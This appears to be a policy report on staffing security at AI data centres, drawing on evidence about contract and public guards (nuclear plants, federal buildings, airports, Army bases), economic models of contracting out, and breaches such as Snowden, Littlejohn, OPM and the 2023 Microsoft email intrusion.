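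In 2025 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran 33 exercises at 17 power plants and one nuclear fuel factory, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. It rated 30 of them effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the guards save the plant but the attackers destroy some of the equipment they targeted. The commission rated eight exercises ineffective from 2018 to 2025, with never more than two in a year.

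These results are much better than those from the covert tests described below, and they show that private companies can run capable guard forces under close regulation. They probably overstate the guards' ability somewhat. Each site keeps its normal guards on duty and uses a second team for the exercise, so the participants know an attack is coming. The official threat is also limited, since US rules do not require a nuclear plant to defend itself against an attack by an enemy state.

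The NRC does not publish the results by employer, so they cannot show whether in-house guards do better than contract guards. Even if it did, three disappointing exercises in a year would be too few to tell. The inspections suggest that plants have more trouble with cybersecurity than with stopping intruders. Of 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, 41 concerned cybersecurity and five came from the force-on-force inspections.

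Future results may be harder to trust. After 2028 the NRC plans to stop running the exercises and instead watch each operator run a single one. It wants operators to find their own weaknesses. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Edwin Lyman, a physicist who has long followed nuclear security, compared the new exercises to professional wrestling. The comparison is harsh, but the 2003 tests at Y-12 support the concern about letting guards and their managers set their own tests.

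### The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

Exelon, the owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, hired its guards from the Wackenhut Corporation. In March 2007 a former Wackenhut security manager wrote to the NRC that guards, exhausted by overtime and 12-hour shifts, were taking naps of ten minutes or more and waking one another for radio checks. The manager suggested installing cameras to catch them.

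The NRC's Office of the Inspector General, the regulator's own watchdog, found that the NRC's regional office had asked Exelon to investigate but had not mentioned the trick with the radio checks or the suggestion to monitor the areas where guards waited between patrols. Exelon's investigators never visited the "ready room", where guards could read, eat and rest as long as they were prepared to respond to an attack. They interviewed five managers and nine guards, none from the team that later appeared on video. They found no evidence of sleeping, and the NRC closed the case in August.

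On four occasions a guard filmed inattentive colleagues in the ready room, ten in all, and a New York television station obtained the video in September. The room was locked and a filing cabinet blocked the view from outside, so supervisors could not check on the guards without warning. Even after the video came out, guards from the team told NRC inspectors that they knew nothing about inattentive colleagues.

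Exelon, the guards' supervisors and the NRC all drew criticism. Peter Stockton of POGO said that Exelon had turned down Wackenhut's request in 2006 for $150,000 of improvements to help guards in the ready room stay alert (*Peter Stockton's comments to NRC's Regulatory Information Conference seminar*). Kilbride (2007), a Wackenhut lawyer, told the company's managers that the NRC had also faulted supervisors for failing to correct the guards (*NRC AIT Exit Briefing at Peach Bottom Nuclear*). The NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008) acknowledged that the agency's own procedures gave inspectors no specific guidance on spotting inattentive guards, and that a security inspection a few weeks after the letter did not look into the complaint.

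Exelon ended its contract with Wackenhut and replaced the company's guards with its own at all ten of its nuclear plants (World Nuclear News, *NRC responds to plant security violations*). The NRC proposed a $65,000 fine and, in a letter to two senators, rated the lapse as having low to moderate significance (NRC, 2008).

An Exelon spokeswoman said that monitoring had improved since the change (Fox News' *Sleeping guards lead to 65G fine for nuclear plant operator*). That is plausible, but Exelon was judging its own decision and had changed several other things at the same time. It also published no count of inattentive guards before and after the change.

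Two other facts make it harder to blame the contract. Exelon reviewed all its plants and found no similar problem at the other nine, where Wackenhut also supplied the guards. Peach Bottom had also had an earlier sleeping scandal among the power company's own employees. In 1987 the NRC fined dozens of the plant's operators, who ran the reactors rather than guarding them, for sleeping on duty.

Wackenhut itself may have been part of the problem. The NRC also proposed fining the owner of the Turkey Point plant in Florida $130,000 after Wackenhut guards fell asleep there, according to World Nuclear News. The same corporate group supplied the guards at Y-12, so much of the most damaging evidence about contract guards at nuclear sites concerns one contractor, and another firm might have done better or worse.

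### Covert tests at federal buildings

The Federal Protective Service oversees about 13,000 contract guards, who cost almost $1.7 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. They screen visitors at tax offices, Social Security offices and other government buildings. Inspectors check their work with covert tests, which are unannounced attempts to get a prohibited item or person past the guards.

For GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025), investigators visited 14 buildings carrying a bag that held a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife. The protective service runs similar tests itself. GAO's *Homeland Security*, testimony from 2010, described earlier tests in which guards missed guns and knives. Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren't detecting knives or booze* (2026) reports recent tests at hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which rely mainly on the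 department's own police.

| Tests | Guards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2009 | Contract | Investigators got bomb components past the guards undetected (GAO) |
| Federal Protective Service, 2009 to 2010 | Contract | Guards identified the item in 18 of 53 tests (GAO) |
| Federal Protective Service, fiscal years 2020 to 2023 | Contract | Guards detected the item in about half of 488 tests (GAO) |
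| GAO, report of 2025 | Contract | Guards detected the item in 14 of 27 tests (GAO) |
| GAO, report of 2026 | Mainly VA police | Staff missed a multi-tool with a knife at all 30 hospitals and clinics (Government Executive) |

The rise from a third to a half does not prove that guards have improved, because the tests used different items and buildings. Twenty-seven tests is also a small sample. If guards catch half of all items on average, they would catch between 9 and 18 in about 95% of samples that size. GAO warned that its 14 buildings did not represent the whole country. But the protective service's own larger set of tests produced about the same result, which makes a figure near half more believable.

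Government police had far worse results than contractors, but the main reason seems to have been equipment. Only two of the 30 VA sites had metal detectors. One was switched off, and at the other the alarm sounded but the officers did nothing. Investigators also got into areas closed to the public at eight of 16 sites. In 25 of 26 tests, staff did not respond to someone who appeared to be drinking alcohol in a waiting room. Hospitals are meant to be easy to enter, and 58% of the department's medical sites reported a severe shortage of police. The results therefore show that putting guards on the public payroll is not enough to protect a site, though they do not show that police are worse than contractors.

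The reasons the contract guards failed are less clear. The protective service recorded "human factor" as the cause in more than 80% of cases, but GAO found that some accounts of individual tests described faulty equipment or a badly conducted second search instead. The records did not reliably lead to training that addressed the cause, so guards could fail again in the same way.

Staffing was another weakness. Since 2022 the tax agency has closed 30 of its offices for a full day because there were no guards, and the social security agency has closed offices 510 times. The protective service was also short of staff to oversee the contractors. In 2018 it introduced a computer system to confirm remotely that a qualified guard was at each post, but six years later it was still relying on paper.

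Covert tests don't measure everything guards accomplish. These guards found more than 750,000 prohibited items in four years, though nobody knows how many they missed. GAO also credits them with stopping several attacks, including a shooting at a federal building in Dallas in 2019.

The Department of Homeland Security, which runs the protective service, objected that its inspector general had concentrated on deficient visits to guard posts, which made up less than 1% of all visits (Government Executive, *Oversight of contract security guards at federal buildings is lacking, OIG says*, 2024). However, a guard who is awake, in uniform and properly certified can pass a visit and still miss a knife. The House of Representatives voted 402–0 for a bill that would standardise how the service records test results and require contractors to retrain guards who fail (Government Executive, 2025).

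### Federal and private screeners at airports

Airports offer the fairest comparison. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress replaced private screeners with federal employees at nearly all commercial airports, but allowed five to use contractors as an experiment, and others joined later. Private screeners follow the same procedures and use the same equipment as federal ones, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) supervises both.

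BearingPoint, a consulting firm that the TSA hired, reported in 2004 that the private screeners performed about as well as federal screeners and cost about the same. One of the measures GAO used in a 2012 comparison was how often screeners spotted pictures of weapons that software had inserted into their X-ray images. Some airports with private screeners scored slightly above the national average and others slightly below, and GAO cautioned that the differences might have had causes other than who employed the screeners.

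The cost estimates changed more than the performance scores. The TSA first calculated that private screening cost about 17% more than federal screening. GAO objected that the TSA had left out some of the government's costs, such as workers' compensation and part of its employees' pensions. In 2011 the TSA cut its estimate of the difference to 3%.

Contractors and officials have also cheated together on security tests. In 2006 the Homeland Security inspector general reported that contractor and TSA employees at San Francisco, the largest airport with private screeners, had tipped off screeners about covert tests in 2003 and 2004. The employees tracked the testers through the terminal and passed on their descriptions.

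Federal screeners have also performed very badly. In 2015 news organisations reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past them in 67 of 70 tests.

Whether screeners work for a contractor or the federal government seems to make little difference to airport screening, at least under the programme's unusual conditions. The law requires contractors to give screeners pay and benefits at least as good as those of federal screeners, which leaves less scope to save money by hiring cheaper people. An operator that buys guards from the lowest bidder therefore has little reason to expect the same result. Airports also volunteered for the programme, so those that joined may already have differed from the rest.

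### The Army's contract guards

Federal law normally bars the armed forces from hiring private guards for their American bases. Congress relaxed the ban after 2001, when the Army needed its soldiers elsewhere. By the time GAO reviewed the arrangement in April 2006, the Army had contracted for guards at 57 bases.

GAO found serious problems with vetting. At two bases, the Army discovered that 89 guards had started work despite criminal records, some of which included assault and other felonies. Full background checks took a long time, and the quick initial checks could miss convictions. Training was also poorly documented, so the Army could not be sure that every guard had been trained.

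The way the Army bought the service was partly to blame. It awarded contracts worth nearly $495 million, covering 46 of the 57 bases, without competition, although it knew that competitive contracts were cheaper. It also paid companies more than $18 million in fees meant to reward good performance, which they could earn just by meeting the basic terms of the contract.

These are failures of vetting, training and oversight. GAO did not compare how well soldiers and contract guards stopped intruders, so its review cannot show that the bases became less secure when contract guards replaced soldiers at the gates. It does show that having a military customer does not guarantee good supervision of guards. A data centre on an Army base would need someone to check the guards' records before they started work, whoever paid them.

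### Applying this evidence to an AI data centre

Of these cases, the break-in at Y-12 is probably the one from which data centre operators can learn the most about physical security. Like Y-12, large data centres depend on alarms, cameras and guards working together, and several companies may share a site, as they do at Abilene. If one contractor maintains the cameras and another answers the alarms, the operator needs someone with the authority to order and pay for repairs. Frequent false alarms are also a danger, because guards come to assume that most alarms mean nothing.

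The covert tests are less directly relevant, because guards at a tax office see a stream of strangers carrying ordinary belongings. A data centre has fewer visitors and can require people to leave all bags and electronics outside. But the item its guards most need to find may be a storage drive, which is smaller than a police baton and looks less suspicious. Guards may also stop searching carefully when they see the same engineers every day.

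The value of a search also depends on what the thief wants. Suppose guards catch half of all attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. An employee carrying a complete model on one drive has a 1 in 2 chance of getting out. An employee stealing 20 processors one at a time has a chance of only about 1 in a million:

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

Even mediocre guards can make it hard to steal a lot of hardware, because the thief has to get past them repeatedly. They are poor protection for a file, which has to leave only once. This reasoning fails if a guard is helping the thief or the thief finds a trick that works every time.

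Results from force-on-force exercises apply least well to data centres. Guards at a nuclear plant defend a small number of well-protected targets, and a federal regulator decides what attackers they must be able to beat. No equivalent rule covers commercial data centres. Their chillers and generators often stand outdoors, so a saboteur could do expensive damage without entering the building. Nuclear weapons sites can also detect missing uranium by counting and weighing their stock, but a similar check would not reveal that a model had been copied, because the original stays in place.

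An operator that used its own guards at some sites and contractors at others could make a better comparison by sending testers to both with the same items and under the same rules. It would have to test each group nearly 400 times to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between guards who catch 50% of items and guards who catch 60%, using the usual threshold for statistical significance. The Federal Protective Service took four years to run about 500 tests across the country. A large technology company could afford to test faster, but it would have little reason to publish the results if its guards did badly.

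## When does contracting out security lower its quality?

Contracting out tends to lower the quality of security when the contractor can save money in ways the contract does not forbid and the buyer cannot easily see. A contractor may do as well as an employee, or better, when the buyer can describe what it wants and check that it got it. Economists developed this argument mainly for prisons, and some of the best evidence comes from ambulances, so applying it to data centres takes some judgement.

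### Why security is hard to buy

A company can judge the guards it hires less easily than its cleaners, because it usually sees only that nothing has happened, which may be due to good guards or to a lack of burglars.

Suppose a good guard force leaves a 1% chance of a serious break-in each year, and a poor one leaves a 3% chance. These are the chances of getting through a five-year contract without a break-in:

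Good guards: 0.99⁵ ≈ 95%

Poor guards: 0.97⁵ ≈ 86%

A manager who started out thinking the guards were equally likely to be good or bad would be only 53% sure they were good after five years without a known incident. Reaching 90% would take about 108 such years. A theft can also go unnoticed.

Buyers therefore tend to pay for things they can count, such as hours worked and training certificates. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, found this pattern in the rules for American prisons. The accrediting body had 463 standards for adult prisons. Its food standards were fairly exact, covering calories and the time between meals, but its rule on force left a great deal to guards' judgement. They were to use force "only as a last resort" for purposes such as self-defence and preventing escapes. One Tennessee contract required a quarter of the security staff to have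 a year's experience when the prison opened, but set few other requirements for their quality.

A buyer also cannot list every threat in advance. A guarding or cybersecurity contract signed in 2023 is unlikely to have mentioned AI models that can take over a company network by themselves. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. When something comes up that the contract does not cover, whoever controls the facility decides what to do.

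### An economic model of the choice

Hart and colleagues imagine a government that wants a service and a manager who runs it, either as a contractor or as a public employee. The contract sets a basic service and a price. The manager can then put effort into two things that the contract leaves open:

- Effort *e* goes into cutting costs. It saves c(e) but reduces quality by b(e), for example by replacing experienced guards with cheaper ones.
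- Effort *i* goes into improving quality. It adds β(i), after subtracting what the improvement costs to carry out, for example by redesigning patrols so that guards notice more.

The model measures everything in money, and each unit of effort costs the manager 1. Both sides can see what the manager has done, but neither could prove it in court, so they cannot write it into the contract. The total gain is:

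c(e) − b(e) − e + β(i) − i

The best outcome comes from adding effort until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs. If a prime mark means the gain or loss from a little more effort, the conditions are:

c′ − b′ = 1 and β′ = 1

A contractor controls the facility and can cut costs without asking anyone. It keeps the whole saving, and the government suffers the whole loss of quality. Improvements work differently, because the contractor gets extra money for one only if the government agrees to pay. The model assumes they split the gain equally, so the contractor stops at:

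c′ = 1 and β′/2 = 1

Since b has dropped out of the first condition, the contractor cuts costs too much. It also improves quality too little, because it gets only half the benefit.

A public employee needs permission for either kind of change. The government considers the damage before it approves a cut, so the two sides bargain over c − b. But the employee is in a weak position, because the government may be able to use the idea with somebody else in charge. The symbol λ stands for the share of the gains that would be lost without the original manager. The two sides split that share equally, which gives the employee λ/2 of the gains:

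(λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 and (λ/2)β′ = 1

The employee therefore does too little of both. In this model the contractor is always cheaper, but its quality can be higher or lower than the employee's, because it also has at least as much reason to make improvements.

### A worked example

The choice can go either way, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let c(e) = 4√e, β(i) = 4√i and λ = 0.5. In the first case b(e) = 2√e, so the damage from cost-cutting is half the saving. The contractor's conditions become 2/√e = 1 and 1/√i = 1, which give e = 4 and i = 1. The employee's conditions become 0.25/√e = 1 and 0.5/√i = 1, which give e = 0.0625 and i = 0.25.

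In the second case b(e) = 3.6√e, and the damage is 90% of the saving.

| Case and manager | e | i | Net gain from cuts | Net gain from improvements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage half the saving: best possible | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Damage half the saving: contractor | 4 | 1 | 0.00 | 3.00 | **3.00** |
| Damage half the saving: public employee | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 1.75 | **2.19** |
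| Damage 90% of the saving: best possible | 0.04 | 4 | 0.04 | 4.00 | 4.04 |
| Damage 90% of the saving: contractor | 4 | 1 | −3.20 | 3.00 | **−0.20** |
| Damage 90% of the saving: public employee | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.75 | **1.77** |

The contractor behaves the same way in both cases because it does not bear the damage. It spends 4 on effort to make cuts that save 8. When the cuts do 4 of damage, they have no net effect, and the contractor produces a higher total than the employee because it makes more improvements. When the damage rises to 7.2, the same cuts produce a net loss of 3.2. The employee makes few cuts in either case, so the employee's total hardly changes. The employee becomes the better option when the damage reaches about five-eighths of the saving.

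Before any change in the price, the contractor is 5 better off in both cases, while the government is 2 worse off in the first and 5.2 worse off in the second. A government that expected this could insist on a lower price when it signed, but that would only change who bore the loss, not reduce it.

The result also depends on how a public employer treats good ideas. If λ were 1, meaning the employee was as hard to replace as the contractor, the employee would produce gains of 3.75 and 3.03, more than the contractor in both cases.

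The square roots depart slightly from the original model, in which damage grows at least in proportion to the effort put into cuts. The method still works because the saving minus the damage levels off as effort rises. A more important limit is that the model excludes cuts whose damage exceeds their saving. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that failing to train guards could be such a cut. Leaving a camera broken, as at Y-12, could be another. Where such cuts are possible, the case against contracting is stronger than in the second example.

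Applying the model, Hart and colleagues favour contractors for rubbish collection, where poor work does little harm, and for making weapons, where a buyer can specify and test performance. They oppose privatising the police and armed forces, and lean against private prisons, especially maximum-security ones.

A data centre's security includes work of both kinds. Buying fences, cameras and interlocking doors is like buying weapons, because the buyer can specify what they must do and test them. Guarding is closer to running a prison, especially if the guards are armed. Network defence is harder to classify. New methods matter a great deal, which favours a specialist firm, but the firm could also save money by using tired or inexperienced analysts, and the customer might not find out for months.

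### What happens to work that nobody measures

Rewarding one part of a job can make another part worse. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores, who may spend more time on the tested skills and less on encouraging curiosity or teaching writing. The harder it is to measure the rest of a job, the weaker the case for rewarding the part that is easy to measure. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even when one task can be measured well.

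This problem affects employees as well as contractors. If a data centre pays its guards a bonus for short queues at the gate, they will probably search people faster and find less. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A data centre could judge its gate staff partly on their speed and their results in covert tests, and pay a fixed salary to staff who investigate odd behaviour by colleagues.

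Prison contracts show how much the way a contractor is paid can matter. Mississippi paid private prisons for each occupied bed. Mukherjee (2021) found in *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* that inmates in these prisons served 90 extra days, which offset half of the savings from contracting out. The extra time was linked to a higher likelihood of recorded misconduct, which can delay release. A security firm that charges by the guard-hour has a similar incentive to recommend more guards even when better locks would be enough.

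The strongest test of the theory comes from Stockholm, where private and public ambulances worked side by side. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, studied more than a million call-outs between 2009 and 2016. Dispatchers chose an ambulance by distance and availability, regardless of who ran it. The researchers compared patients who called from the same small area, about 190 metres by 130, where chance largely determined which kind of crew came.

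The county could fine a firm whose crews took more than 90 seconds to set off for an emergency. Private crews set off 8% faster than public crews and reached patients 7% sooner. The contracts had no fines linked to patients' health, and the private crews' patients had a 1.4% higher risk of dying within three years, an increase of 0.42 percentage points on a rate of about 31%. Knutsson and Tyrefors estimate that this amounts to about 420 additional deaths for each year of the contracts.

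Private crews left 32% more patients at home, although they gained no money by doing so. The most likely explanation is staffing. Staff turnover was about 66% higher at the private firms, hours were longer, and hourly pay was at least 7% lower by the researchers' estimate. An hour of private service cost the county €93.9, about 20% less than the public provider's €116.7. Even on a conservative estimate, the lost years of life were worth considerably more than the money saved.

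The evidence about the cause is weaker than the evidence about the deaths, because nobody assigned staff to the two kinds of employer at random. Ambulance crews also make medical decisions that guards do not, but a data centre could easily write the same kind of contract. If it fined a guarding firm for slow responses to alarms and checked nothing else, the guards might arrive quickly without knowing what to look for.

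### Loyalty and probity

For some government work, probity may matter more than cost and quality. The economist Oliver Williamson used the word in *Public and Private Bureaucracies* (1999) to mean loyalty and honesty in carrying out the state's business, and argued that tasks such as foreign policy depend on it. A strong incentive to save money can be dangerous in such work. Williamson thought government agencies suited it better because their staff have secure jobs, follow detailed rules and gain little from cutting costs. He still regarded public agencies as a last resort, for work that markets, contracts and regulation would handle even worse.

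Most work at a data centre's gate does not need this kind of loyalty to the state. The argument is more persuasive for people who vet staff, investigate suspected spies or hold the keys to classified systems. A contractor in one of these jobs may have to report something that could lead their employer to lose the contract.

Hart and colleagues argue that a government can immediately dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but might have to wait for a private army to break its contract before dismissing it. The private army's owners could also refuse to help in an emergency unless they were paid more. Guards at a single data centre have far less power than an army, but replacing an entire guard force or a cloud provider's security team during an attack would still be difficult.

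Public employment does not guarantee loyalty, however. Robert Hanssen, who sold American secrets to Moscow over two decades, was a career FBI agent. *Governance as integrity* (2019) criticises Williamson's theory using the example of the United Nations' internal oversight bodies, and considers independence as well as probity. The two can conflict, since an inspector may have to embarrass the organisation that pays them. Dagdeviren and Robertson found very little support for Williamson's wider approach to contracts in the history of water and sanitation, though those services need less secrecy than national security does.

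### Can competition, reputation or testing solve the problem?

Supporters of contracting reply that a firm which does poor work will lose customers. Hart and colleagues agree that this could solve the problem completely if the users of a service bought it directly, could judge its quality and had plenty of suppliers to choose from. Customer choice may be why some private care does well. Knutsson and Tyrefors cite Swedish research in which private nursing homes had lower death rates than public ones, and suggest that their own results may differ because ambulance patients cannot choose their provider.

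The people whose tax records are in a data centre cannot choose its guards or watch them work. An agency can choose for them, but competition between bidders may just reward the lowest price. The company ESMOR won a contract for an immigration detention centre in New Jersey partly because its bid assumed lower wages than a rival's. The contract allowed ESMOR to hire guards who had previously guarded goods in warehouses, and ESMOR broke the contract's training requirements. When a riot started in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. This is only one case, and Hart and colleagues also blame the immigration service for not enforcing the contract.

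Reputation works better when failures become known, as Wackenhut's did at Peach Bottom. But the poor guard force in the earlier example would have an 86% chance of finishing its contract without a break-in, and could use that record to win the next one.

Frequent testing is a better answer because it produces evidence without waiting for an attack. In the economic model, when a test exposes a cost cut, the contract can cover it, so the contractor has to take the damage into account. Guards will also prepare for the tests, so the tests need to be varied, unannounced and out of the guards' control, unlike the mock attacks at Y-12 in 2003.

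Paying for results can help when the results are frequent enough to measure. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reported Mukherjee's view that British prison contracts that paid for performance had reduced reoffending. Cheng and Long (2018) report in *Improving police services* that a programme that put more visible police patrols in the French Quarter of New Orleans reduced robberies by 37.4%, and they think good monitoring and incentives can make policing more effective. Neither method transfers easily to a data centre that may go ten years without a serious break-in.

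Better-written contracts might also have prevented some of the harm in Stockholm. IFN, the Swedish research institute where Knutsson and Tyrefors work, has a follow-up project on whether stricter requirements and more expert buyers can overcome the problem.

The case for public employees also has weaknesses. Their employer may ignore good ideas, and it can leave them short of equipment, as the veterans' hospitals did with their police. Politics can also distort the choice. Hart and colleagues argue that officials who want to reward unions or supporters with jobs will keep too much work in-house, while officials who take bribes will contract out too much, because a contractor can pay more for a favourable deal. In 2014 a federal indictment accused Mississippi's prisons commissioner of taking bribes from a man who owned or represented private prison companies, and the commissioner later pleaded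 guilty.

### A company's own guards, and losses that fall on the public

In-house guards at a private company are much like the public employee in the model. Their manager needs the company's permission to leave a post empty, and the company will consider the risk to itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research showing that electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent agents, when the work was hard to measure. The same reasoning suggests that an AI developer should directly employ the people who watch for insider threats, even if it hires a firm to patrol the car park.

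This solves only the problem between the company and its guards. The company can still save money at the expense of everyone else. Hart and colleagues note that a private firm's owners and managers can share the gains from excessive cost-cutting while ignoring the harm to society.

Suppose a security measure costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance that someone steals a dangerous AI model from 3% to 1%. A theft would cost the developer $300 million and the public another $700 million, for instance through cyberattacks that use the stolen model.

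Yearly benefit to the company: 2% × $300 million = $6 million

Yearly benefit to everyone: 2% × $1 billion = $20 million

The company would lose $4 million a year by buying the measure, even though the measure is worth twice its price. It would turn it down whether it used its own guards or a contractor's, even if everyone involved were careful and honest. A small developer may have even less reason to buy it, because a company that goes bankrupt does not pay for harm beyond what it owns.

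Some companies will spend the extra money anyway, to keep government customers or because their managers care about the public. A government that doesn't want to rely on this can pay part of the bill, make the company liable for more of the harm, or require the measure by law. The United States chose legal requirements for nuclear power plants.

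## What do breaches of government data show about contractors and agencies?

Breaches of government data are better evidence about contracting than most failures by guards, because courts and official inquiries have reconstructed several of them almost day by day. In the best-known American cases since 2013, the contractors and most of the agencies that hired them made serious mistakes. How much each side can see and control depends on whose computers hold the data. If a contractor's employee works on a government network, the firm chooses the person, but only the agency can see what that person does there. If a supplier keeps the data on its own systems, it controls both the staff and the machines, and the agency may see very little.

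### Edward Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). The fullest official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), parts of which remain secret.

Snowden worked for the CIA before becoming a contractor. In spring 2009 he joined a firm that supported the NSA. The NSA looked him up in a shared database of security clearances and found nothing against him. A new entry appeared in his record about three weeks later, but the NSA did not hear of it. The CIA knew about the entry, and in 2010 it refused Snowden access to CIA information. Two years later he was working at an NSA site in Hawaii.

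A private firm, USIS, finished a routine background check of Edward Snowden in May 2011. It did not verify his time at the CIA or speak to his supervisors there. It also found no character references beyond the two he had named, his mother and his girlfriend. The government paid USIS for each completed file, however little work the firm had done. It later accused USIS of passing off at least 665,000 unfinished checks as complete between 2008 and 2012, and the firm gave up $30 million in payments to settle the case.

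In Hawaii, Snowden was a systems administrator for Dell, a subcontractor to CACI. On 12 July 2012 he began copying files in bulk, using download tools already on the network for administrators. Moving large numbers of files was part of his job, so the copying set off no alarm. He also searched colleagues' personal drives and got several of them to give him their credentials. A fellow administrator noticed that he was storing far more than other people and asked why, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties.

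In March 2013 Edward Snowden moved to the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, for a job that let him see more documents. His new desk lacked the kind of computer he had been using to get files off the network, so he went back after hours to his old desk, a 20-minute drive away. The new job gave him no reason to be there. In May he told his supervisor that he needed two weeks off for medical treatment, and flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen started looking for him on 3 June, the first Monday after his leave ended, and reported him to the NSA on 5 June, the day the first newspaper story came out.

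The committee says Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents. According to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016), he and other critics rejected its conclusions. The committee did not interview Snowden or his immediate colleagues, so its judgements about his motives are less reliable than its dates, many of which come from an NSA timeline. Many people regard him as a whistleblower, and an appeals court later ruled that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which he exposed, was unlawful. The NSA's failure to notice the copying matters whether or not he was a whistleblower, because a foreign spy in the same job could have taken the same files.

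Making Snowden a government employee would probably not have helped. The NSA offered him a staff job after he had begun copying files. He had passed the entrance test using answers he found in those files, and he turned the job down because he wanted a higher salary.

### Charles Littlejohn and the tax records

Charles Littlejohn, another Booz Allen employee, worked at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) between 2018 and 2020. According to court papers, he wanted Donald Trump's tax returns. He disguised his searches by making them broad, and uploaded the results to a private website because the IRS watched for large downloads. Washington Technology's *Treasury cancels all Booz Allen contracts* (2026) reports that he leaked information about 406,000 people and businesses, an approximate figure. He gave Trump's records to the *New York Times* and those of other wealthy people to ProPublica,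 a non-profit news organisation. Littlejohn pleaded guilty in October 2023 and received the maximum sentence of five years.

The Treasury, which oversees the IRS, did not punish Booz Allen until 26 January 2026, when it cancelled all 31 of its contracts with the firm. The contracts were worth $4.8 million a year, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Cancels Contracts with Booz Allen Hamilton* (2026). That is about 0.04% of Booz Allen's annual revenue of about $12 billion, though the publicity may have cost the firm more. The Associated Press' *US Treasury Department ends contracts with Booz Allen Hamilton* (2026) placed the decision among the administration's acts of retribution against the president's perceived enemies. The decision is therefore a poor guide to what usually happens to a firm whose employee steals data.

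Security Management's *Treasury Cancels Contracts* reports that Booz Allen replied that it stored no taxpayer data and had "no ability to monitor activity on government networks". The article also reports that the Treasury did not receive an order to create an insider threat programme until 6 January 2020, when Littlejohn had been at the IRS for more than a year. The firm's reply is fair but incomplete. Only the IRS could have spotted Littlejohn's searches, but Booz Allen was responsible for how well it chose him.

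### The Office of Personnel Management

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps the US government's personnel records and, when it was breached, ran most of the government's background checks. Hackers whom officials have linked to China were in its network as early as July 2012, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016). In March 2014 OPM learned that a third party had spotted data leaving the network. To learn more, OPM left the intruder in place for two months, during which the intruder took documents describing the agency's systems.

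On 7 May a second intruder logged in with an OPM account belonging to someone at KeyPoint, a private firm that carried out background investigations. On 27 May OPM expelled the first intruder but did not know about the second, who copied the background investigation files in July and August. The thefts continued in December, with personnel records that OPM kept in an Interior Department data centre, and the following March, with fingerprints.

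The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Cyber Aware Case Study* gives the totals as 4.2 million personnel files, background investigation data on 21.5 million people, and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. The investigation files covered drug use, debts and mental health, information that a foreign intelligence service could use to blackmail or recruit officials.

OPM raised the alarm on 15 April 2015, after a contractor on its security team noticed traffic to the website opmsecurity.org. Someone had registered the site under the name Steve Rogers, the real name of the comic-book hero Captain America. A contractor thus helped find the breach, although the intruder had got in with another contractor's account.

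The argument over blame started at once. OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, testified that the hackers had used a KeyPoint credential but said she had no evidence that the company was responsible, according to Nextgov's *How Hackers Unlocked OPM Systems and 6 Other Things We Learned* (2015). KeyPoint's Eric Hess denied that the company was at fault, and PBS reported his explanation that the credential was for an employee's OPM account. An official timeline described in FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015) lists how the hackers got the credential as "unknown".

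The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee later blamed the OPM hack on "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*. The committee's Democrats put part of the blame on contractors, including KeyPoint, according to CyberScoop.

The case against OPM is stronger. A federal appeals court summarised it in 2019 in *In re: U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation* (FindLaw), taking the victims' factual claims as true because the case had not reached trial. OPM's inspector general had reported serious weaknesses every year from 2007 to 2013. OPM failed to complete 11 of the 21 security assessments due in 2014. The inspector general advised shutting down the systems without valid approval, but OPM kept them running. It also had not encrypted Social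 Security numbers.

The intelligence office thinks that requiring a second proof of identity at login would have stopped the hackers from keeping their access. If so, KeyPoint may have let one password be stolen, but OPM's choices made that password enough to reach millions of files. The court also refused to extend the government's legal immunity to KeyPoint, because the company had not shown that the government directed its alleged security failings. Under a 2022 settlement, the victims received $63 million, of which KeyPoint's successor paid $3 million. That split is consistent with the evidence, though a settlement is not a finding of blame.

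### The theft of State and Commerce Department email

In a 2023 breach of government email, the supplier, Microsoft, made the mistakes and an agency discovered them. Hackers linked to China began reading State and Commerce Department email in Microsoft's cloud that May. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, explains how they did it.

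When someone logs in to Microsoft email, the company's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can forge passes and log in without a password. The hackers had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced these keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process led to a major outage. It had no system to warn staff about old keys. A separate flaw let passes signed with the consumer key open government and business accounts too, so the hackers could get into almost any account on the service.

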